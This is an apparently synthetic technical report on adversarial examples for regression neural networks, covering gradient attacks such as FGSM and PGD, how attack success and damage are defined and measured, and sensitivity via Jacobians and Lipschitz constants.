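# Adversarial Examples in Regression Networks

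## Regression networks, input perturbations and the first attacks

A regression network is a neural network whose output is a number, or a list of numbers, on a continuous scale. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) note in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that engineers use regression models to monitor aircraft engines and predict when machines need maintenance, and that hedge funds use them too. An adversarial example for a regression network is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that the prediction is badly wrong. Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "aeroplane", and most of the literature still concerns classifiers. The two kinds of network share the same mathematics until the last step, where a classifier picks a category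 and a regression network outputs the number itself.

### Squared error and the two gradients

A regression network f takes an input vector x of n numbers and produces a prediction f(x) of the true answer y. Training adjusts the weights, the tunable numbers inside the network, until the predictions fit examples with known answers. The usual measure of misfit is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Its average over many examples is the mean squared error, and the square root of that average, the root-mean-square error, has the same units as the prediction. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an error of £20,000 on a house price counts four times as much as one of £10,000. When the output is a vector, such as the colours a network assigns to every pixel of a grey photograph, the squared errors of the components are added together. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) use this form in *Perturbation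 Analysis of Learning Algorithms*.

A gradient is a list of slopes. During training the data stay fixed, and the gradient with respect to the weights shows how the error would change if each weight moved a little. The training algorithm then moves every weight a small step downhill. An attacker holds the weights fixed instead and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how the error would change if each input number moved a little. One procedure, backpropagation, computes both by working backwards through the layers. In a linear model, f(x) = w·x, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products, both gradients fit on a line:

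- with respect to the weights: 2(w·x − y) x
- with respect to the input: 2(w·x − y) w

Training adjusts the weights using gradients that depend on the inputs, while an attacker perturbs the inputs using gradients that depend on the weights. Squared error measures only the predictions at the training points, so ordinary training does not directly limit how steeply the prediction changes around those points.

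### The size of a change

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the model's inputs, and the perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. Size is commonly measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single input, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If a model has 100 inputs and each changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is 0.1 and its ℓ2 norm is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Changing only one input, by 1, gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm ten times as large. An ℓ∞ budget therefore permits a small change to every input, while an ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one input.

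Neither norm means much unless the inputs share a scale. A table of houses may list floor area in square metres and distance to a station in kilometres. Practitioners usually standardise such features by subtracting each feature's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A change of 0.1 is then a tenth of a standard deviation for every feature. If station distances had a standard deviation of 2 km, that change would be 200 metres. Pixels already share a scale, commonly 0 to 1. An 8-bit image records brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a change of 0.1 to a pixel is about 25 steps. Standardising works least well for tables of mixed data. A yes-or-no feature cannot change by a tenth of a standard deviation in reality, but an attack that treats all features alike will still make such changes.

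### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Biggio and Roli (2017), whose survey *Wild Patterns* sets out the standard vocabulary, place a gray-box attacker in between, who may know the features and the type of model but not the trained weights. This attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model and attack it in the hope that the result also fools the target. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks an image model knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone who knows the model's task can guess what kind of data it was trained on.

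Black-box access to a regression model reveals a lot about the model because every query returns a number rather than a category. If a linear model has 100 weights, an attacker can recover all of them with 101 queries, one at a starting point and 100 that each change a different input slightly from that point.

The attacks relevant here are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of a surveyor's model that values a house 1 km from a station at £500,000 and an otherwise identical house 4 km away at much less. The owner of the second house understates the distance to raise the valuation. Claiming to live next door to the station would raise it most, but the surveyor would notice, so the owner understates the distance only by a plausible amount. The perturbation budget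 represents this limit.

Poisoning is a different attack, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, for instance through compromised sensors, so that the model learns the wrong function. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study poisoning in regression. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, lists evasion and poisoning under separate headings. The rest of this report does not cover poisoning.

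### One hundred small weights

Even in a linear model, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the prediction. Suppose a model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can move each input by 0.1. Moving one input shifts the prediction by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one. Each of the 100 shifts then raises the prediction, for a total increase of 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. Moving every input the opposite way lowers the prediction by the same amount.

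If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the perturbation has the same size as before, 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 1 in the ℓ2 norm, but the individual shifts of ±0.01 mostly cancel. Their total has mean zero. Because the variances of independent terms add, its standard deviation is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the typical random shift is a tenth of the deliberate one.

With n inputs, weights of size m and a step of ε, the chosen signs shift the prediction by εmn and random signs shift it by about εm√n, a ratio of about √n. At 10,000 inputs, with the same weights and step, the shifts are 100 and 1. The ratio is smaller when the weights differ in size, and it approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. Under an ℓ2 budget, the ratio is roughly √n whatever the weights, because the worst direction is along w and a random direction in n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to it.

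A tester who adds random noise to the inputs will therefore almost never find the worst case. In the 100-input model, only one sign pattern in 2¹⁰⁰ produces the full rise of 1.0. Even a rise of 0.5 requires at least 75 of the 100 signs to agree with the weights, which happens about three times in ten million. The noise test is still useful in regression, because the output visibly changes where a classifier's category would stay the same. For a linear model, the typical change under random signs multiplied by √n is an upper limit on the change an attacker can cause with the same step. Reporting the typical change as the model's sensitivity understates the danger, here by a factor of ten.

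Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved the corresponding result for classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. Noise in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the category. The theorem holds for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones with only slightly curved boundaries between categories. It carries over to a linear regression model because a classifier's boundary is the set of points where a score crosses a threshold, so reaching the boundary means changing the score by a fixed amount. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a randomly selected part of the input space. With one per cent of the dimensions available, the required perturbation is ten times as long as the worst case, however many inputs there are.

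Trained networks show a similar gap between random and adversarial perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured it in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. On small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs each, a gradient-based attack fooled their two-category networks on about 90 per cent of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to twice as long as the smallest successful attack. At least one of these caused an error on only 0.17 per cent of the vulnerable images. The figure rose to 2.6 per cent at five times the attack's length and 41 per cent at ten times. Noise at ten times the length would almost never have caused an error in an exactly linear model of that size, so the square-root rule overstates the gap for these networks. Even at five times the attack's length, a test with random noise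 would still have passed nearly all the vulnerable images as safe.

### From spam filters to the fast gradient sign method

Deliberate attacks on learned models are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, used gradients to attack trained classifiers, including small neural networks.

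Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues drew wide attention to adversarial examples, and coined the term, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer, and found one, usually too faint to see, for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51 per cent, even though the digits were hardly readable. Networks trained on different data also misclassified many of the altered images.

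That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the training error, θ the weights, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every input with a nonzero slope moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the error. This is the 100-weight calculation with the network's local slopes in place of w, and for a linear model it finds the exact worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images. They concluded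 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, though others have since disputed this explanation.

For a regression network with squared error, the gradient in the formula is 2(f(x) − y) ∇ₓf(x), so FGSM pushes a prediction that is already too high further up and one that is too low further down. When the prediction is exactly right, f(x) − y is zero and the formula gives no direction. Balda and colleagues had this problem with their colouring network. The attacker there does not know the true colours and must use the network's own output instead, which makes the apparent error zero. They therefore took the gradient at a random point close to the input.

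### The first general studies of regression

Work on regression mostly dealt with special cases until December 2018, when two papers took up regression networks in general. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, trained small networks with one hidden layer on six prediction tasks. They normalised the features with statistics from the training data, gave the attacker white-box access, and limited perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. They attacked with FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller gradient steps. The table gives the mean squared error of their undefended networks on test data, averaged over six training runs.

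| Quantity predicted | Inputs | Clean error | FGSM | PGD | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 3.3 |
| Murders per community | 101 | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 1.1 |
| Position of a CT slice in the body | 384 | 94.1 | 516 | 522 | 5.5 |
| Malware risk score | 482 | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 | 4.8 |
| Ship compressor decay | 16 | 0.00034 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 | 51 |
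| Ship turbine decay | 16 | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 | 95 |

The house prices are in thousands of dollars, so the root-mean-square error rose from about $3,800 to $7,000. The ratios in the last column depend partly on each model's clean error. The two ship models have only 16 inputs but show by far the largest rise, partly because their clean error was so small that any shift would be large by comparison. The murder model was already off by about 43 murders before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose. The √n rule compares a deliberate perturbation with a random one on the same model, so it cannot be used to rank different models by their number of inputs. On five of the six tasks, PGD did barely more damage than a single FGSM step, as expected if these small networks are close to linear within the budget.

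Balda and colleagues attacked networks that process images and compared each attack with random noise of the same size. Their autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, were fairly robust overall, although the one trained on handwritten digits removed random noise but not adversarial noise. The colouring network was much less robust. It gave visibly different colours to two grey photographs that looked nearly identical, and an attack using repeated gradient steps lowered its output quality by more than 10 decibels, which means the mean squared error became more than ten times as large.

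Some later figures for undefended models are more extreme than any in the table. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attack raises the root-mean-square error on a wine dataset from 0.75 to over 15, which is about a 400-fold increase in mean squared error.

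## What counts as an adversarial example when the output is a number

A classifier's label changes only when the input crosses a boundary between categories, so a successful attack is easy to recognise, as when a picture of a cat is labelled "aeroplane". A regression network has no such boundaries. Almost any change to its input changes the output slightly, and much of that change is harmless or even correct. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, note that regression has no natural margins and no formal definition of an adversarial attack. Researchers have not agreed on a definition for classifiers either. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err, judged by a standard of correct behaviour.

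For a regression network, an attacker picks an altered input x + δ from a set of allowed inputs and succeeds if

|f(x + δ) − r| > τ

Here r is the reference value that the prediction should be close to, and τ is the output tolerance. If the output is a vector, a norm replaces the absolute value. The formula does not specify which inputs are allowed, which value to use for r, how large τ should be, or what the attacker wants.

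### The allowed inputs

Most experiments allow any input within a distance budget ε of x, measured by a norm. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) uses a more general form in which each x has its own set A(x) of allowed inputs, with a norm budget as a special case. This is useful because many realistic attacks do not fit a norm budget. For example, *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) adds fog to road scenes, which changes most of the pixels considerably. It allows any change that would leave a human driver's steering the same.

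A badly chosen limit can allow changes it should exclude. Benfield and colleagues restrict their dishonest homeowner by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the true and reported feature vectors but ignores their lengths. A homeowner who doubled every figure, including the floor area, the number of rooms and the distance to the station, would score a perfect 1, the same as one who changed nothing.

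### Three reference values

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers compare the prediction at x + δ with one of three reference values: the model's own prediction at x, the true value at x, or the true value at x + δ. The paper is about classifiers, but its definitions extend directly to other measures of error, including those for regression.

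The house-price example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each extra kilometre from the station lowers a house's true value by £30,000, so the first house is worth £500,000 and the second, 4 km away, is worth £410,000. An attacker can change the second house's distance by up to 1 km, and the tolerance is £25,000. The table shows, in thousands of pounds, how four models value this house at 4 km and at an altered distance of 3 km, where the true value would be £440,000.

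| Model | Prediction at 4 km | Prediction at 3 km | Change in own prediction | Error against true value at 4 km (410) | Error against true value at 3 km (440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 410 | 440 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Unresponsive | 410 | 410 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Starts too low | 390 | 420 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Starts too high | 430 | 440 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Every 30 in the last three columns exceeds the tolerance. The exact model is right at both distances, yet the attack succeeds against it under two of the three reference values. The unresponsive model passes those two tests only because its output doesn't depend on the station, and it fails the third. Nguyen and Raff similarly argue that, in training, a model whose output changes less than the true value does has not yet learned the true function, so penalizing its sensitivity would move it further from that function.

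The other two models differ in their clean error. One starts too low, and the attack raises its prediction by £30,000, from £20,000 below the true value at 4 km to £10,000 above it, which makes the model more accurate by that standard. The other starts too high, and its prediction moves by only £10,000, but that takes it past the tolerance.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the true value at x + δ as the default and show that the other two reference values can also make a model look too robust. They studied rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. If the true rule lists 4 bits and the learned rule lists 20, an attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, but at most 5 to make that output wrong for the changed input.

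### A nearer station or a false report

The right reference value depends on whether the house is really 3 km from a station. If a new station opens 3 km away, the house is worth £440,000, and a model that raises its valuation is correct. If the owner lies about the distance, the house is still worth £410,000. The input is the same in both cases, so a model must return the same valuation and cannot be right in both. Even the exact model overvalues the dishonest owner's house by £30,000. The surveyor can measure the distance, or use a model that gives distance less weight and accept some error on honest reports. Benfield and colleagues train a model on misreported features paired with true values, which also trades accuracy on honest reports for accuracy on false ones.

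For a false report or a tampered sensor, it is right to hold the true value fixed. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) study sensor tampering in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. They trained four networks to approximate a slow simulation of a heat exchanger of the sort used in advanced nuclear reactors. The 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flow at 100 points along the wall. The outputs are the pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. The attacker replaces a few sensor readings, each with a value within one standard deviation of its training average. Roy and colleagues use the model's prediction on clean inputs as the reference, which is close to the truth because the model's error on those inputs is only about 1.5 per cent.

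Their results show how far a tampered sensor could mislead an operator. They are weaker evidence of a flaw in the networks, because a perfect simulator would also respond to the false readings. On three of the four networks, every successful attack on a single input changed the fluid's speed or temperature. Pressure losses in a channel rise roughly with the square of the speed, so raising the speed from 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, the two ends of the attacker's range, should increase them by about a quarter. Running the original simulation on the altered inputs would show how much of the change in the networks' output is correct.

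### Why most experiments hold the true value fixed

Test data contain the true value at x, but the true value at x + δ is usually unknown. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives this as the reason for measuring classifiers against the original label. Nguyen and Raff admit in a footnote that they assume an unchanged true value for simplicity and that this is not strictly correct. Theoretical work often does the same. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) defines an attacked error that compares the prediction at the altered input with the true function at the original one.

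The assumption is reasonable when changes within the budget move the true value only a little compared with τ. A 200-metre change in station distance alters the true price by £6,000, which is well within a tolerance of £25,000, but the effect of a 1 km change is not. The assumption is safe when estimating a person's age from a photograph, because faint changes to the pixels do not alter the person's age. It is least safe for tables of physical or economic measurements, where the inputs help to determine the true value.

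Some attacks cause errors so large that the assumption hardly matters. The attack on a wine dataset described earlier raised the root-mean-square error to over 15. If those wines are scored from 0 to 10, as wine-quality data usually are, altering a wine can change its true score by at most 10, so the error would still be at least 5.

Sometimes even the true value at x is missing, as it was when Balda and colleagues attacked their colouring network, and the clean prediction has to replace it. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the clean prediction only when there is no recorded answer, because an inaccurate model's own prediction is a poor reference. A model in use has no recorded answers, so *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) centres its certificates on the model's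 own prediction. Zhang and Frank average a network's predictions over noisy copies of the input, and they criticise earlier certificates for using the original network's output as the reference when the averaged model is the one in use. A certificate centred on the model's own prediction guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

For an accurate model, measuring an attack against the model's own clean prediction or against the fixed true value gives similar results, because the attacked error differs from the movement of the prediction by at most the clean error. Peng and Yang prove a version for averages, in which the attacked squared error is between one fifth of and twice the sum of the clean squared error and the worst squared movement. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) bounds the attacked squared error by the clean squared error plus a constant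 times the largest movement. For predictions and true values between −B and B, the paper gives 3B as a sufficient constant, but the correct figure is 4B, because the rise in squared error is the movement multiplied by f(x + δ) + f(x) − 2y, which can be close to 4B.

Peng and Yang also separate the true value from the recorded answer, which contains noise. For example, a house may sell for more than it is worth because two buyers wanted it badly. Their own measure takes the true value to be the average answer for inputs like x, and keeps that value fixed when an attack changes the input. Even a perfect model then has some error under attack wherever the true function slopes, which limits what any training method can achieve.

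### How large an error has to be

A reported success rate means little without the tolerance, which is how far the prediction must move for an attack to count as successful. By altering one reading, Roy and colleagues moved the prediction by more than 10 per cent in 87 to 100 per cent of 310 test cases, depending on the network. The success rate was 52 to 71 per cent at a tolerance of 20 per cent, 9 to 25 per cent at 30 per cent, and zero at 40 per cent.

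The tolerance τ should be based on the consequences of an error, which can vary from one input to the next. Machiraju and Balasubramanian count a steering attack as successful if it moves the predicted angle by at least a set amount, the same for every scene. An error of 1 degree in the angle of the front wheels carries an ordinary car about 30 centimetres sideways over 10 metres. On a straight road with a metre to spare on each side, the car stays in its lane and the next prediction can correct the error. In a narrow bend with 20 centimetres to spare, the car crosses the line. A single tolerance for both roads either misses the dangerous error or counts the harmless one, so τ needs to depend on x.

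A percentage tolerance would be worse for steering. On a straight road the correct angle is close to zero, so a tolerance of 10 per cent of the angle would be tiny, and the standard would be strictest where errors matter least. Percentages suit quantities that stay well away from zero, such as house prices.

### Any large error or a chosen one

An untargeted attacker wants the largest possible error in either direction. Yu and colleagues consider only this aim, looking for the allowed input that maximises the error against the recorded answer. A targeted attacker wants a particular output z. Benfield and colleagues describe a homeowner who wants a higher valuation and sets the target z = y + ν, the true value plus a desired gain. The homeowner minimises (f(x + δ) − z)², which also penalises overshooting the target and so helps avoid a suspiciously high valuation.

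The two aims can require opposite changes. One model in the table values the house at £390,000, which is £20,000 too low. Suppose its prediction keeps changing by £30,000 per kilometre. An untargeted attacker would overstate the distance as 5 km, pushing the valuation down to £360,000 and the error up to £50,000. An owner who did this would lose money. Most people with a motive to attack a regression model care about the direction of the error. In *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index*, Levin, Meng and colleagues attack a network that estimates body mass index from a photograph of a face, and warn of insurance fraud. A fraudulent applicant would presumably want a lower estimate, so a large upward error would be useless to them.

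A targeted attack can also achieve the attacker's goal without counting as an adversarial success. If the homeowner's desired gain ν is £10,000 and the tolerance is £25,000, the owner can get exactly the valuation they want while the error stays within the tolerance.

### Three measures of damage

Gupta and colleagues report three measures. For K test examples with a single output, let cₖ = |f(xₖ) − yₖ| be the clean error on example k and aₖ = |f(xₖ + δₖ) − yₖ| the attacked error.

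- Mean absolute error under attack: (1/K) Σ aₖ
- Fooling error: (1/K) Σ |f(xₖ + δₖ) − f(xₖ)|
- Symmetric percentage measure (SMAPE): (2/K₊) Σ (aₖ − cₖ)/(aₖ + cₖ), where the sum includes only the K₊ examples on which the error rose

The table gives the results for the attack and for Gaussian noise, both with an ℓ2 size of 0.1 on standardised inputs.

| Quantity predicted | Clean mean absolute error | Same, noise / attack | Fooling error, noise / attack | SMAPE, noise / attack |
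|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.0064 | 0.0065 / 0.0103 | 0.0013 / 0.0040 | 0.33 / 0.62 |
| Red wine quality | 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.41 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 1.68 | 1.68 / 2.40 | 0.05 / 0.72 | 0.09 / 0.58 |
| Flight arrival time | 0.0092 | 0.0096 / 0.0209 | 0.0026 / 0.0118 | 0.45 / 0.96 |

Mean absolute error under attack includes the error the model already made on clean inputs. Reporting the clean error as well shows how much the attack added. The wine model's error, for example, rose from 0.47 to 0.58, so most of it was there before the attack.

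Fooling error does not show whether a prediction moved towards or away from the recorded answer. Random noise moved the wine predictions by 0.04 on average, yet their mean absolute error fell from 0.47 to 0.46 because some predictions moved towards the recorded answer. In their attacks, Gupta and colleagues choose the sign of each perturbation to push the prediction away from the recorded answer, so the fooling error almost equals the rise in mean absolute error on all four datasets. Fooling error also does not measure accuracy, so a model that always returned the same number would score a perfect zero.

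SMAPE omits the most information. It leaves out every example on which the perturbation helped, so noise that made the wine model slightly more accurate overall still scores 0.34, not far below the attack's 0.41. It also doesn't reflect the size of the damage, so accurate models can score badly because of trivial errors. An attack that moves an exactly correct valuation by £1 scores 2, the maximum, while one that raises an error from £10,000 to £40,000 scores only 1.2.

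All three are averages, so a few very bad predictions can be hidden by many good ones. When the output is a vector, a large error in one part of a prediction can be hidden in the same way. Roy and colleagues found local velocity errors larger than the whole normal range in fields whose overall error was much smaller. A success rate at a stated tolerance, or the worst error on the test set, reveals large errors that an average can hide.

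### Outliers, noise and distribution shift

An outlier is an input unlike most of the data, such as a house with thirty bedrooms. The model may value it badly, but nobody chose it to cause that error. Unlike an outlier, an adversarial example can look ordinary. When Roy and colleagues altered the fluid's speed or temperature, the altered input still described a normal operating condition. After every successful attack on a single input, the outputs also passed a check that flags values more than three standard deviations from the average. When three or more inputs were altered, at most 28 per cent passed.

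Roy and colleagues argue that their altered inputs would also pass checks on several readings at once, but this is doubtful for the heat-flow readings. In their data, the 100 values always form a smooth curve of the same shape, and only its height varies. A single altered value breaks the curve even if it is unremarkable on its own, so a check that compares neighbouring readings should catch it.

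Unlike an attack, ordinary noise is not chosen for its effect. On the heat exchanger, random changes within the same limits moved the prediction by more than 30 per cent in at most 8.7 per cent of cases, while the search succeeded in 9 to 100 per cent, depending on the network and the number of inputs altered. Part of the gap comes from knowing which inputs matter. A random test that alters one of the 102 inputs picks the speed or the temperature only about once in fifty tries.

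Distribution shift is a change in the whole population of inputs, or in how they relate to the answers. For example, a recession that lowers all house prices will make an old valuation model wrong about nearly every house. Peng and Yang treat attacks that alter the distribution of future data as a separate problem from attacks that alter each input within its own allowed set. A foggy morning is a distribution shift for a steering network trained in sunshine, but Machiraju and Balasubramanian's fog is adversarial because they trained an image generator to produce fog that changes the predicted steering angle.

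## How sensitivity is measured: slopes, Lipschitz constants and near-jumps

A network's error under attack depends on the attack and the test inputs as well as on the network itself. Researchers also measure sensitivity from the network's slopes, which limit how far any attack can move the output.

### The Jacobian and its norm

Close to an input x, a network behaves almost like a linear model:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x) δ

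The Jacobian J(x) is a table of slopes with one row per output and one column per input. For the heat-exchanger networks described earlier, it has 102 columns and thousands of rows. For a network with a single output, it has one row, which is the gradient.

The operator norm of the Jacobian is the largest output change per unit of input change, over all directions v:

‖J‖ = max ‖Jv‖, where ‖v‖ = 1

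Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and each output rises by 2 for every unit increase in the matching input and by 1 for every unit increase in the other. Raising both inputs by 0.1 raises both outputs by 0.3. Raising one input by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes each output by only 0.1. The operator norm is the amplification in the worst direction, which here is 3. Gradient attacks search for that direction.

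The norm of a Jacobian depends on the norms used to measure the input and the output. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, allow a different norm for each. For a single output and an ℓ2 budget, the operator norm is the length of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute slopes, because the attacker can move every input by the full amount. The linear model with 100 weights of ±0.1 has a gradient of length 1, and its absolute slopes add up to 10. The worst perturbation in that example had an ℓ2 size of 1 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, so both norms give an output change of 1.0 (1 × 1 and 10 × 0.1). The number also depends on the units, since a slope of £30,000 per kilometre is the same as £30 per metre.

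### From slopes to Lipschitz constants

The Jacobian describes one point, but an attacker can move some distance away from it. The Lipschitz constant L covers a whole region. It is the smallest number that the ratio

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

never exceeds for any two different points in the region. The global constant covers every possible input, and a local constant covers a neighbourhood, such as all inputs within the budget of x. Setting x′ = x + δ and multiplying out gives the bound that makes the constant useful:

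|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

The Lipschitz constant L equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region, provided the region contains the straight path between any two of its points. Each short step along the straight path from x to x + δ moves the output by at most the step's length times the largest Jacobian norm on the path. The step lengths add up to ‖δ‖, so the output moves by at most ‖δ‖ times that norm, and L cannot exceed the largest norm in the region. L cannot be smaller either, because for a short enough step in the worst direction from the steepest point, the ratio of output change to step length is as close to the largest norm as we like. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses this equality as the starting point for estimating L.

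If a valuation model has a Lipschitz constant of £30,000 per kilometre, misreporting a distance by less than 833 metres cannot change its valuation by more than £25,000.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Some designers fix the constant in advance. By contrast, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that standard attention, the mechanism that lets language models weigh each part of an input against the others, has no finite global constant because its slopes grow with the size of its inputs. The function x² has no finite global constant for the same reason, since its slope is 2x. Both have a finite constant on any bounded region.

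### Jumps, kinks and steep slopes

Descriptions of fragile networks often run together three different things:

- **A discontinuity** is a jump in the output. A function that equals 0 below x = 1 and 1 from there on has no Lipschitz constant, because two points on either side of the jump can be as close together as one likes while their outputs still differ by 1.
- **A kink** is an abrupt change in slope with no jump in the output. The function |x| has a kink at zero, yet its Lipschitz constant is 1, the same as that of the straight line f(x) = x.
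- **A steep slope** is a large output change per unit of input change, with or without kinks.

Most regression networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe the functions these networks compute as continuous and piecewise linear. Each piece is a region of the input space in which the same neurons are on, meaning that they pass their input through. Within a piece the Jacobian is constant:

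J = W_L Φ_{L−1} W_{L−1} … Φ₁ W₁

Here L is the number of layers, each W is a layer's weight matrix, and each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. When the input crosses into the next piece, a neuron switches on or off and the slopes change abruptly. The network's output does not jump, because the neuron's output is zero when it switches.

The output of a ReLU regression network has no jumps unless someone adds a step such as rounding, whereas a classifier's predicted category jumps. Brau and colleagues note that only a classifier that always gives the same answer could satisfy a Lipschitz condition.

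The slope does not exist at a kink, but this causes only a minor problem. Software that computes gradients must still return a value there, and that value can be wrong. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. At x = 0, a program that sets the slope of ReLU to 0 computes a slope of 0 for the whole function, while one that sets it to 1 computes 2. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a condition on the weights that rules out such errors. *LipBaB* (2021) notes that one can ignore kinks when calculating the Lipschitz constant, since the slopes on either side already include the largest one.

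Smooth activations remove the kinks but do not limit the steepness. Luo and colleagues list the largest slope of each common activation. It is 1 for both ReLU and softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and about 1.13 for GELU, another smooth activation. The weights multiply these slopes, so a smooth network can be as steep as one with kinks.

### A ramp 0.01 wide

Take a function of one input that is 0 up to x = 1, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1.01, and stays at 1 from there on. Two ReLU neurons are enough to build it:

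f(x) = 100 ReLU(x − 1) − 100 ReLU(x − 1.01)

The ramp has a slope of 100. At x = 0.98 the slope is zero, yet raising x by 0.05 moves the output from 0 to 1. The table compares the true change in output with two predictions: the slope at the starting point times the budget, and the local Lipschitz constant times the budget.

| Starting point | Budget ε | Slope at the point × ε | Local constant × ε | Largest actual change |
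|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.025 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.005 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.005 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The local slope predicts the change in output exactly as long as the perturbation stays on the same linear piece. Beyond that, it can underestimate or overestimate the change. At 0.98 it misses the ramp, and at 1.005, halfway up the ramp, it predicts a change ten times too large because the ramp soon ends. A small gradient at a test input therefore shows that the network is insensitive there only if the linear piece extends at least as far as the perturbation budget.

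The bound given by the local Lipschitz constant is never smaller than the actual change, but it can be larger. With a budget of 0.05 at x = 0.98, the bound is 5 because it applies the steepest slope to the whole path, although only a fifth of the path is steep.

Smoothing the corners makes little difference. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has a maximum slope of 1/4, so setting z = 400(x − 1.005) gives a smooth curve that also reaches a slope of 100. At x = 0.98 its slope is about 0.018, which predicts a change of 0.0009 for a step of 0.05, but the actual change is 0.9999. The slope still has the right sign, so an attack such as FGSM, which uses only the sign, would step in the right direction. The ReLU version has a slope of exactly zero at that point, which gives the attack no direction.

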